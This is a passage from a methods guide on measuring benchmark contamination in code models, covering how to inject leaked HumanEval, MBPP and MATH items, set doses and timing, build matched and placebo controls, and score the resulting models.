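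For HumanEval, a realistic injection is the plain benchmark file. MBPP's descriptions are ordinary sentences that evaluators wrap in their own prompts, so it is worth training one contaminated arm on the plain files, which is closer to an accidental leak, and another on the exact prompt, which is closer to the worst case.

### Verbatim or reworded

Problems also leak in altered form, for instance when someone posts a solution in another programming language. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that rewording does not make a leak harmless. They had a strong language model, such as GPT-4, rewrite each test item, and rewrite it again if an overlap detector still recognized the original. For HumanEval, they changed the coding style, names and implementation, and also translated the problems into C,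 JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. They then fine-tuned two CodeLlama models, which are open code models. The table gives pass@1 on the original HumanEval, in percent.

| Fine-tuning material | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| The test set itself | 100 | 100 |
| Reworded Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| Translation into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| All five other languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |

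Reworded Python produced about half as much gain as the test set itself in the smaller model, and about 70% as much in the larger one. Translation into C produced about a fifth as much in both. We can infer little from these numbers about the size of the effect in pre-training, because the fine-tuning data contained nothing but the leak. Yang and colleagues also had no control model fine-tuned on other exercises, so some of the gain may be ordinary learning. More recently, Spiesberger and colleagues found that the semantic duplicates of MBPP described earlier raised scores about half as much as exact duplicates did.

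Researchers do not agree on how much rewording makes an item new. Yang and colleagues count a reworded problem as contamination. *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, which compares forms of leak in code, builds its uncontaminated test data by altering leaked items, changing 20% to 25% of each on average. The same reworded problem could therefore count as contamination in one study and as clean data in another. An experimenter who injects reworded problems should at least run the rewritten solutions against the benchmark's tests and record how much of the text has changed.

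### How many copies

A dose can be given as copies, as exposures or as a share of the training data. If a corpus contains *c* copies of a benchmark of *T* tokens, and training makes *e* passes over the corpus and processes *D* tokens in all, then

exposures = c × e and share = c × e × T / D.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) varied the dose over an unusually wide range in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, which has also appeared as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They used MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems, each with a worked solution and an answer that software can check. MATH is more like a code benchmark than any multiple-choice test is, because a model has to write out a solution, often a long one.

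One study trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. This is roughly the ratio that the "Chinchilla" scaling study found to give the best model for a fixed amount of computing. The corpora were web text with 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, and one model was trained for each combination of model size and number of copies. The copies replaced web text, so adding more of them did not change the total number of tokens.

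Models trained on up to about 10 copies scored close to the uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near their ceiling. This locates the threshold only roughly, because there was one model per combination and the numbers of copies tested were far apart. The models always chose the most probable next token, and random sampling lowers the scores.

Far fewer copies are enough to raise scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. Bordt and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model on 7 billion tokens, close to the largest MATH model in both size and length of training. With four copies of each leaked question, accuracy was 11 percentage points higher on leaked questions than on held-out ones, and with 12 copies it was 25 points higher. Their questions averaged about 50 tokens, compared with about 280 for a MATH problem with its solution, and the model only had to rank the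 right option highest. Scores on MATH also fell as solutions grew longer. Copy counts from multiple-choice experiments are therefore a poor guide for code, where a single wrong token can make a program fail.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the models on problems in which they had changed either the wording or the numbers, but not both. Scores fell to the near-zero level of the uncontaminated models, and no reported score was above 0.04%, even at 316 copies. These models had memorized text without learning any usable mathematics from it. But models this small can solve almost none of MATH, so the test could not have revealed a modest gain in skill. A larger model that already knows some mathematics might apply more of what it memorized to a reworded problem.

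### What a leak does to the loss

Besides scoring answers, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss on the reference solutions, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives each correct token. They fitted the loss separately for each number of copies *R*, as a function of training compute *C*:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)).

Here C is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. C₀ and α determine how large the rest of the loss is and how fast it shrinks as C grows. The estimate of E was 3.594 without a leak and 0.0347 with 316 copies, which correspond to typical probabilities of 2.7% and 96.6% for the correct token.

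With even a single copy of the test set in the training data, almost all of the models had a loss below 3.594, the estimated lowest loss that any amount of clean training could reach. That estimate relies heavily on extrapolation. Each three-parameter curve was fitted to at most five model sizes, with one run per size, and the limit applies only to this corpus of web text.

A single copy lowered the loss but hardly increased the number of problems the models solved. An experimenter can therefore use the loss to check that the model was trained on the injected data, even at doses too small to affect pass@1.

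### Why "100 copies" does not carry over

The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies come to 140 million. That is 2% of the roughly 6.9 billion tokens used to train the 344-million-parameter model, and 21% of the 680 million used to train the 34-million-parameter model. The table gives this share for each model size, with a dash where the copies would not fit into the training budget.

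| Parameters | Training tokens | 10 copies | 100 copies | 316 copies | 1,000 copies | 3,162 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 0.68 billion | 2.1% | 21% | 65% | – | – |
| 62 million | 1.24 billion | 1.1% | 11% | 36% | – | – |
| 93 million | 1.86 billion | 0.8% | 7.5% | 24% | 75% | – |
| 153 million | 3.06 billion | 0.5% | 4.6% | 14% | 46% | – |
| 344 million | 6.88 billion | 0.2% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 20% | 64% |

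Schaeffer and colleagues do not list which model sizes received which doses, but much of this can be inferred from the token budgets. At 20 tokens per parameter, 1,000 copies fit only in the budgets of the three largest models, and 3,162 copies only in that of the largest. Consistent with this, the paper's appendix mentions a 344-million-parameter model with 3,162 copies. Doses that fill much of the budget also displace web text, so the contaminated model differs from its control in more than the leak. The smallest model with 316 copies saw only about a third as much web text as its control.

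For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, 100 copies of MATH are 0.1% of the training data, and a 2% share would require about 2,000 copies. Developers usually train on far more tokens than that. OLMo-7B was trained on 2.46 trillion, about 350 per parameter, so 100 copies would be less than 0.006% of its data, and a 2% share would require about 36,000.

Matching the benchmark's share of the training data does not make doses equivalent across model sizes. In the MATH experiment, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, although the copies made up a smaller share of their data. *The Contamination Paradox* (2025), by several of the same researchers, proposes that memorization depends on a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorizing the test set would reduce its training loss). It measures the dose as the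 benchmark's share of the training tokens and lets the response vary with model size. Hubble's results also suggest that frequency relative to corpus size matters. A figure such as "100 copies" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of parameters and training tokens.

Training length has a large effect by itself. Schaeffer and colleagues extended some runs to 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the original number of tokens, using only fresh text. The extra data lowered the loss on MATH for lightly contaminated models, as more training normally does, but raised it for heavily contaminated ones by diluting the contamination. The effect reversed at 32 copies for the smallest model and at a single copy for the 93-million-parameter model. Bordt and colleagues found the same dilution in accuracy. In a 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 points after training on twice the Chinchilla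 amount of data, but had no measurable effect at 15 times that amount.

The small size of code benchmarks adds another complication. If a HumanEval problem with its solution takes about 200 tokens, the whole benchmark has about 33,000. In the largest MATH model's token budget, 100 copies would be 0.05% of the data, a fortieth of MATH's share, though the model would see each problem just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues used only one benchmark, so their results can't show whether exposures per problem or total share matters more, and an experiment on code should report both.

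A leak also raises scores only if the model already has some ability at the task. Kocyigit and colleagues injected translations from Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, languages they had deliberately left out of the corpus. After 100 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 BLEU from Yoruba to English, compared with 1.4 for the clean model. A small model trained on web text with hardly any Python might show just as little effect from a HumanEval leak, but that would not mean such leaks are harmless.

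### Where in training to put the copies

Kocyigit and colleagues injected the test set at 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread it at random between the 30% and 90% points. With 100 paired copies, the 8-billion-parameter model's German-to-English score rose to about 70 BLEU just after the early injection, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps or so. The late injection caused a smaller spike but left a higher final score, 47.6 compared with 33.6 for the clean model. Spreading the copies out produced no spike and tended to give the highest final score.

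Most of the effect of an early leak also fades in other experiments, but results differ on whether late or evenly spread copies have more effect. Bordt and colleagues also found the strongest effect for questions that recurred throughout training. In Hubble, however, insertions in the last quarter left more memorization than insertions over the whole run. The results may differ because Hubble's last quarter ran to the end of training, while Kocyigit's late injection was a concentrated burst followed by clean text for the last tenth of the run. Kocyigit and colleagues also suggest that the usual cap on the size of each training update may have limited what the model learned from concentrated test data. They used a single seed and a single data order, so small differences between their schedules are weak evidence.

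These results matter for matched extended pre-training, which can only inject contamination late. Kocyigit and colleagues worry that such experiments exaggerate the effect of a leak during ordinary pre-training. That is likely if the real leak came early and a lot of clean training followed, but less clear if the copies were scattered across a web corpus, because in their own experiments evenly spread copies had a larger effect than late ones. Scattered copies are the more realistic default, since developers normally shuffle their data.

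Godey and colleagues built Gaperon, a family of open French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, along with deliberately contaminated versions called Garlic. The 8-billion-parameter Garlic model was trained on a mix of ordinary data and the entire test sets of popular benchmarks for the last 100 billion of its 4 trillion tokens. The researchers tried benchmark shares of up to 75%, and the higher shares meant hundreds of passes over the same test items.

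The gains were smaller than one might expect. The average score matched that of Qwen-2-7B, another open model, only when the benchmark share reached 16%, and the leak did not produce perfect scores on the test sets. Godey and colleagues suggest that the ordinary data in the mix kept the model from overfitting completely. The largest model gained more: with five solved examples in the prompt, the Garlic version scored 79.8% on MMLU at 24 billion parameters and 64.9% at 8 billion, while the versions without leaked test sets scored about 52% at both sizes.

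Those versions also differed in other parts of their final training mix, so they are not matched controls. The benchmark collection included training sets as well, so some of the improvement may be real learning. At a benchmark share of 16%, accuracy on CareQA, a benchmark outside the collection, rose from 39.4% to 56.3%, so treating the whole rise on the leaked benchmarks as overestimation would be a mistake.

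Position in the data pipeline also matters, because quality filtering and deduplication change the share of benchmark items in the corpus. Godey and colleagues hid 35 items from the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA among 99,965 web documents and ranked all the documents with four quality filters. The filter used for OLMo-2's training data put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that top 5%, the share of those items in the corpus would rise about twentyfold. Deduplication lowers the share by deleting repeated copies. A team that injects items before these two steps therefore has to count the copies that remain, while injecting them afterwards lets it control the number of copies directly.

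### What to log about each injected item

Wei and colleagues' method for correcting scores requires the developer to know which items went into the training data and how often. The same records let other researchers convert a dose to a different model or reanalyze the results. For each item, the log should contain:

- the benchmark's name and version, the item's identifier, and the exact injected text
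- the form: description, solution, both apart or both together
- whether the text is verbatim or reworded and, if reworded, by what method, how much of it changed, and whether the solution still passes the tests
- any wording taken from the evaluation prompt
- what else was in the same document, including other test items and their order
- its length in tokens, and whether the training software cut it short
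- the number of copies planned, the number left after filtering and deduplication, and the number of exposures during training
- the benchmark's share of all training tokens, along with the model's parameter count
- how the team assigned the item to its dose, with the random seed for the assignment
- the training step of every exposure, the learning rate at that step, and the number of tokens that followed the last one
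- the text that each copy replaced, if any
- any copies or close variants that were already in the corpus

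## Keeping the control clean and matched

The control arm has to match the contaminated arm in everything but the injected items, and its training data should not contain the benchmark. A careful team can match the two arms almost perfectly, but getting a clean control is much harder, especially for code.

### Matching the training runs

The safest procedure is to build the control's data first and make the contaminated version from it.

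1. Filter, deduplicate and shuffle the corpus, turn it into tokens, and cut it into training sequences. This is the control arm's data, in its final order.
2. Choose ordinary documents at random from those about as long as the test items, and record the seed for the choice.
3. Overwrite the chosen documents with test items and leave everything else in place.
4. Train both arms from the same starting weights, with the same batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule.

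Adding the items to the corpus instead of replacing text causes two problems. First, training software usually joins documents end to end and cuts the result into fixed-length sequences, so an extra 200 tokens near the start shift every later cut by 200 tokens, and the two models read differently divided text for the rest of training. Second, the extra tokens lengthen the run. Most schedules lower the learning rate gradually over a planned number of steps, so a longer run changes the rate at nearly every step. A hundred copies of HumanEval, at roughly 33,000 tokens each, would add about six steps at a batch size of 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That hardly matters, but the largest dose in the MATH experiment was 64% of the training budget.

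When leaked text replaces ordinary text, the control is trained on some documents that the contaminated model is not, and the choice of those documents can affect the results. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, ranked the documents in DCLM, a web corpus, by how closely their word frequencies resembled those of seven English multiple-choice benchmarks. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens each. Discarding the least similar fifth of the documents raised average accuracy on those benchmarks from 58.9% to 61.0%. A team that made room for a very large leak by deleting text that looked like junk could therefore produce a gap of a couple of points even if the leak had no effect. Choosing the documents to remove at random prevents this.

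Equal token counts do not guarantee similar data either. Another selection method in the same experiments, DSIR, favored short documents, so it took about 300 million of them to fill the 70-billion-token budget. They averaged about 230 tokens each, compared with about 1,800 for the first method. A version of DSIR with less of this bias scored 62.9% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for the original trained with the same seed. The two versions also chose documents with different content, so length may explain only part of the difference. Still, replacing short documents with short test items is easy and keeps the mix of lengths the same in both arms.

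Training on different random samples of the same corpus produces slightly different models. When Kim and colleagues changed only the random choice of documents from FineWeb-Edu, another web corpus, the standard deviation of average accuracy was 0.3 to 0.5 points. Changing the training seed had an effect of similar size. Both arms should therefore use the same sample. Some chance variation will remain, because the two models' weights differ from the first injected item onward, and small differences can grow.

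### The placebo arm

Even with a perfectly matched control, part of the gap may come from training on problems in the benchmark's format. A placebo arm separates this format effect from the effect of training on the test itself. It receives the same number of problems as the contaminated arm, in the same format and with solutions from the same source, but none of the problems are in the test set. Its score is S_F in the earlier formula for the format effect.

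MBPP makes this easy, because 474 of its 974 problems lie outside the test split. HumanEval has no spare problems, so a team would have to write some. The team could also leak a different random half of the benchmark to each arm, so that each arm serves as the other's placebo. Singh's experiment with invented facts used this design. The drawback is that the comparison leaves out spillover between the halves.

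Spiesberger and colleagues included a placebo-like control in their fine-tuning experiments. They searched Olmo 3's training data for the examples most similar to each benchmark, left out those that duplicated a test problem, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on the rest. The table compares the result with their runs on exact duplicates. Scores are percentages and gains are percentage points.

| Benchmark | Untouched model | Placebo | Exact duplicates, leaked half | Gain over untouched model | Gain over placebo |
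|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 46.4 | 48.8 | 63.0 | 16.6 | 14.2 |
| MuSR | 66.0 | 68.6 | 87.9 | 21.9 | 19.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 22.9 | 48.4 | 11.5 | 25.5 |

The placebo made little difference on MBPP and MuSR, and its 2.4-point gain on MBPP is smaller than the standard error of either score. On ZebraLogic it lowered accuracy by 14 points, so measuring the effect of the leak against the placebo more than doubles the estimate. Most of the similar examples in the corpus were logic puzzles far easier than ZebraLogic's, which may be why training on them lowered accuracy. A placebo set should match the test problems in difficulty as well as in topic.

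A control arm trained on ordinary data can get worse as training continues. In the experiment that replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR problems, the contaminated version of Olmo-3-7B scored 56.5% on the held-out half after five passes through the data, and the clean version scored 57.4%. After ten passes, the contaminated version led 62.4% to 51.0%, and more than half of that lead came from the clean version's decline.

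Placebo problems also need screening, because a similar problem can be a reworded test problem. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four grades of overlap between programming tasks.

| Grade | Test problem | Training problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | Return the largest element of a list of integers | Find the largest number in an array |
| Nearly identical | Return the largest element of a list of integers | Return the largest value in a list and its position |
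| Shared logic | Return the longest string in a list, settling ties alphabetically | Print the longest string in a list |
| Unrelated | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path in a weighted graph |

A placebo set should contain nothing from the first two grades. If it includes problems that share logic with the test problems, the placebo arm also learns the techniques that the test requires, and the remaining gap between the arms is closer to pure recall.

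Di and colleagues' detector rewrites all task descriptions in a common format, discards pairs whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) are far apart, and has a language model grade the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader, it achieved an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.91 on 540 hand-labeled pairs. It also ignores trivial tasks, such as summing a list, because they occur everywhere and would inflate a count of leaks. Many MBPP problems are about that simple, so a team screening for an MBPP experiment should probably include trivial tasks.

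### Benchmark problems already in the corpus

The control's corpus may already contain the benchmark. To find out how common this is, Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 GB of text in total. For each benchmark problem, they retrieved the training texts with the most similar embeddings. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the benchmark problem.

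Every MBPP problem and 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set had at least one semantic duplicate. In one MBPP problem, for example, the task is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution uses a stack, while a document in the training data has a function that flattens the list recursively.

Filters that look for shared text miss nearly all such cases. The team reproduced several developers' published decontamination procedures and some standard methods, then measured the share of confirmed duplicate pairs that each would have removed. They did not run the two code-specific methods on Codeforces.

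| Filter | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4, shared strings of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3, shared 13-word sequences | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Near-duplicate detection plus 13-word sequences | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | – | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings | – | 0.20% |
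| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

False alarms could inflate the finding about MBPP. The judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a hand-labeled sample. At that rate, with a hundred candidates per problem in each dataset, nearly every problem would get at least one false alarm. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs to reduce this risk. More convincingly, the single closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP problems, which false alarms cannot explain.

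The definition is also broad, since it includes training tasks that require more than the test problem does. Riddell and colleagues applied a stricter standard, a perfect match, and found only about a fifth of MBPP in StarCoderData. The tasks are so basic that any large collection of Python will include most of them, and removing every trace of them from the control would also remove a lot of ordinary code. For MBPP, a realistic experiment measures the effect of adding verbatim copies to a corpus from which a model can already learn many of the solutions.

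A team should still screen the corpus before creating the two arms and report what it found. Computing embeddings for the 260 GB took about two days on eight H100 GPUs, so screening the corpus of a small experiment is feasible. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a classifier to replace the more expensive judge on MBPP. The classifier found 89% of the duplicates in a validation set, and 98% of the pairs it flagged were correct.

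### Benchmark problems already in the checkpoint

In extended pre-training, both arms inherit whatever the checkpoint has memorized. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, describes a continuation probe that can reveal this. The evaluator gives a base model three solved examples and a HumanEval problem, but disables the rules that normally end the output after the answer. The model keeps writing and often produces more problems in the same format. Software compares these with the rest of the benchmark, excluding everything in the prompt. A problem counts as leaked only if the model reproduces both its description and its reference solution in full, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing.

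The table gives the results for four public base models. The HumanEval scores come from separate, ordinary evaluations and are each model's best over several prompt formats.

| Base model | Description and solution reproduced | Description reproduced | HumanEval score | Points left to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 78.0% | 98.8% | 1.2 |
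| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 22.0% | 76.4% | 23.6 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 18.9% | 88.7% | 11.3 |

Injecting HumanEval into either of the first two models would be pointless, because the control would already score close to 100%. With the other two, there is some room for the contaminated model to score higher than the control.

A shared leak usually shrinks the gap even when the control is well below the ceiling. Suppose that both arms already know a share *q* of the benchmark by heart and solve a share *p* of the other problems unaided. Suppose also that the injection teaches the contaminated model a share *m* of the problems it could not otherwise solve. Then

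measured gap = (1 − q)(1 − p)m,

whereas from a clean start the gap would be (1 − p)m. With *p* at 30% and *m* at 50%, the effect from a clean start is 35 points. If *q* equals the share of problems that each model reproduced in full, the measured gap is 32.7 points for Hy3-preview-Base, 31.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, 9.2 for MiMo-V2.5-Base and 1.3 for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. Semantic duplicates have a milder effect, because they raise *p*. If they raise it from 30% to 40%, the gap falls from 35 points to 30.

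A leak shared by both arms can also widen the gap between them if scores jump once the number of copies passes a threshold, as they did on MATH. If both arms already contain fifty copies and the injection adds fifty more to one of them, the hundred copies together might cross a threshold that fifty would not. The injection would then raise the contaminated model's score more than it would have if the data had started clean.

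Before choosing a checkpoint, a team should run the probe on it, and should prefer a model whose training data the team can search. Finding nothing with the probe does not prove that a model is clean. On MBPP, for instance, the probe found no complete matches in DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base or Hy3-preview-Base, but it allowed only 256 tokens of output, compared with 1,024 on HumanEval, which left little room for the model to produce further problems. Injecting problems written after the checkpoint's release offers better protection.

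### Altering the test items instead of retraining

Researchers who alter code problems instead of retraining a model mostly use three kinds of change. Identifier renaming gives functions and variables new names. Refactoring changes a program's structure but not what it does, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Rewriting rephrases the problem description or slightly changes the task.

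Refactoring is of little use on HumanEval or MBPP, where the model sees a description and perhaps the function's first line, but never the reference solution. It matters when the model has to complete partly written code. In an early test of these methods, *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024) gave eight code models Python functions with the last line missing and counted how often each model supplied it correctly.

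All eight models scored 2.1 to 5.9 percentage points higher on functions from late 2023, after their training cutoffs, than on functions from 2021. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern. Cao and colleagues suspect that AI assistants had written much of the newer code, which would make it easier for similar models to predict. The newer functions also came only from GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars, while the older ones had no such restriction, so the two samples may have differed in quality.

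The team then altered the 2021 functions in five ways. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

| Alteration | Average over eight models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Converting loops | +5.5 | +1.7 to +11.4 |
| Flipping `if` conditions | +0.7 | −3.4 to +4.6 |
| Replacing variable names with synonyms | +0.4 | −1.4 to +3.7 |
| Adding unused parameters | −1.9 | −7.2 to 0.0 |
| Adding decorators that measure time and memory | −7.6 | −15.9 to −1.9 |

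The rise after converting loops is probably misleading. The published scores on the original code fit the full sample of 384 functions, but the scores on the converted code fit a sample of 122. The team seems to have compared functions that contain loops with functions of every kind, and functions with loops may have more predictable last lines. The scores on code with decorators fit all 384 functions, and every model did worse on that code. But a decorator puts unrelated code in front of the function, which could lower the score of even a model that had memorized nothing.

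The difficulty of altered items should be checked. Length and complexity are easy to compare and can catch alterations that went wrong. Cao and colleagues used cyclomatic complexity, which counts the decision points in a program, and cognitive complexity, which also accounts for nesting. By both measures, the functions with decorators were about as complex as the originals, yet the models performed much worse on them. Renaming does not affect these complexity measures, but it can change what the code appears to mean. In one function, the automatic renaming changed `encoded`, the name for a video file in base64 format, to `ciphered`, although the program encrypted nothing.

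A better check is to give both versions to a model known to be clean. In the earlier notation, with C for the contaminated model, N for the clean one, A for the original problems and A′ for the altered ones,

drop due to memorization = [S_C(A) − S_C(A′)] − [S_N(A) − S_N(A′)].

If altering the problems lowers the contaminated model's score from 60% to 45% and the clean model's from 30% to 25%, greater difficulty accounts for 5 points of the contaminated model's 15-point drop and memorization for the other 10. This assumes that the alteration is equally hard for both models and that memory of the original problems does not interfere with solving the altered ones.

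The reference model must also be clean. Spiesberger and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on MuSR and on two of their altered versions of it. Accuracy was 84.0% on the original problems, 79.8% on the lightest alteration and 76.4% on the heaviest. Accuracy may have dropped because the alterations made the problems harder or because GPT-4.1 mini had trained on the originals, and we can't tell which from these scores.

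Later tests have not settled how well altered items work. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CODECLEANER*, offer a toolkit with 11 automatic refactorings. In one function from the Python library scikit-learn, 41% of the text matched public training code. Changing the naming style lowered this to 21%, and flipping an `if` condition lowered it to zero. Applying all the refactorings reduced the overlap in their data by 65%. But the team judged the toolkit by overlap and by how predictable the code was to models, and did not measure task scores. Low overlap is a poor substitute for task scores, since Yang and colleagues' reworded HumanEval problems raised scores a lot despite passing an overlap detector.

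*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats a more recent test called MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 software engineering tasks and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's solve rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Without a clean model's scores on both versions, we cannot tell how much of these large drops comes from the changed tasks being harder.

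### Removing a leak and retraining

An injection experiment can also be run in reverse, by removing benchmark text that a corpus contains by accident and training again. Kim and colleagues did this to test whether contamination explained the benefit of choosing documents that resemble the benchmarks. They deleted every DCLM document that shared a 13-word sequence with any of 303,139 benchmark questions, which removed 0.13% of the 630 million documents. Then they repeated the selection on the remaining documents and retrained the models from scratch with the same seed. The table gives average accuracy on the seven benchmarks, in percent.

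| Choice of training documents | Original corpus | After removal | Effect of the leak (original minus cleaned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the benchmarks | 62.39 | 62.17 | +0.22 |
| DSIR | 59.42 | 59.88 | −0.46 |
| Random | 58.26 | 58.77 | −0.51 |

After decontamination, choosing similar documents still gave an advantage of 3.4 points over random choice, compared with 4.1 before, so contamination explains little of the advantage. With one run per cell and standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points between seeds, the effect of the leak itself is too small to distinguish from chance. A scan of the corpus flagged only 161 of the 36,934 test questions, and leaving those out of the scoring hardly changed the advantage.

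Kim and colleagues conclude that a model trained on the cleaned data cannot have memorized the test items. That is reasonable for verbatim copies, but a filter based on 13-word sequences misses reworded ones. None of their benchmarks tests programming, so their study does not carry out the experiment on leaked code solutions that Riddell and colleagues proposed.

Removing an existing leak lets experimenters study it in its natural form and dose. However, they can remove only what a search finds, and documents that match a benchmark are not a random sample of the corpus. In FineWeb-Edu, for example, 11% of the questions in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had a match. The matches were with the reading passages, which do not reveal the answers, so deleting those documents would remove useful text along with any leak. To keep the comparison fair, experimenters can delete the same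 number of similar documents without matches from the other arm.

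## Deciding when and how to score the two models

The same two models can differ by several points or not at all, depending on what the team measures, when in training it measures it, and how the models generate answers. A team that makes these choices after seeing the scores can choose its own result, even without meaning to.

### Measures of success and measures of copying

One HumanEval problem, which Chen and colleagues print as an example, asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero. Suppose the following solution leaks and a contaminated model reproduces it exactly:

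```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)
```

A model that works out the problem for itself might write a different program that is also correct:

```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for x in lst[::2]:
        if x % 2 == 1:
            total += x
    return total
```

A third model might reproduce the leaked program almost exactly but write `i % 2 == 1` instead of `i % 2 == 0`, which selects the odd positions. For the list [5, 8, 7, 1], the first two programs return 12 and the third returns 1. The table shows how the three programs score on three measures. The last row gives the share of 12-token sequences in the function's body that also occur in the leaked version.

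| Measure | Exact copy | Different but correct | One character wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests (pass@1) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Similarity to the leaked program | Maximum | Low | High |
| 12-token sequences copied | 100% | 0% | 47% |

Pass@1 should be the main outcome because it is the benchmark score that a leak distorts. Copied and independent solutions count equally towards it, so only the comparison with the control arm shows how many passes are due to the leak. The other measures can help explain a gap in pass@1, but they can't replace pass@1 as the main outcome.

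The scoring software needs checking too. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran MATH's own reference solutions through the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used evaluation program, it marked only about 70% of them correct. The program removed a marker around each final answer before parsing, but the parser needed that marker. Such a fault affects both arms but still distorts the comparison. If a scorer rejects 30% of correct answers at random, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. For code, the equivalent check is to run every reference solution against its tests before scoring any model.

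CodeBLEU is a common similarity score for code. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, defined it as

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · weighted BLEU + γ · syntax match + δ · data-flow match,

with each weight at 0.25 by default. BLEU counts short token sequences shared with the reference. The weighted version looks at single tokens and gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens. The syntax match compares the structure of the two programs and ignores names, while the data-flow match compares where each variable gets its value. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function for the mean of an array that differs from the reference only in returning `x` instead of `y`. It is wrong, but it has a BLEU score of 95.47 and a syntax match of 100. Only the data-flow part penalizes the mistake properly, and it makes up just a quarter of the total.

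CodeBLEU is a weak indicator of correctness. On a version of MBPP with about 100 tests per problem, *MATCH* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.19 between CodeBLEU and the share of tests passed. *CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark of concurrent programs, reports that some incorrect programs scored higher than correct ones. *CrystalBLEU* improves on BLEU by ignoring token sequences that unrelated programs often share, such as boilerplate. It distinguishes similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as effectively, but it still measures only similarity. A leak could therefore raise either score by making a model's programs look more like the reference, even if no more of them pass the tests.

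Checks for verbatim copying have the same weakness. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks models to build whole codebases that already exist in public repositories. In 30 of 186 tasks, more than half of the 12-token sequences in Claude Fable 5's code also appeared in the original repository, but high overlap did not reliably mean that the model had solved the task.

Copying checks also miss solutions that a model has learned but writes differently. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared checkpoints from before and after a late stage of training. They gave each checkpoint the first line of a function from that stage's data, along with the code before it, and had a coding agent run the original and the model's version on about ten inputs. They counted the two as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched. For Olmo 3 with 32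 billion parameters, a BLEU threshold of 0.75 missed 92.2% of the functions flagged by running the code, and 66.9% of the functions it did flag did not behave like the originals. The later checkpoint had also seen much other code, so some matches may reflect better programming rather than memory. The study used ordinary functions from real projects, so the error rates could be quite different on short exercises like MBPP's.

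The loss on the reference solution does not depend on the model's output. It is the most sensitive sign of exposure, as shown by the results for the MATH models trained on a single copy. But a model that solves a problem differently may give the reference solution a low probability, so a lower loss in the contaminated arm doesn't imply a higher score.

### Scoring before and after post-training

Most people use models that have been trained further after pre-training. Developers fine-tune them on worked examples or use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to generate answers that earn high rewards. Kocyigit and Yildirim followed a leak through these later stages in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*.

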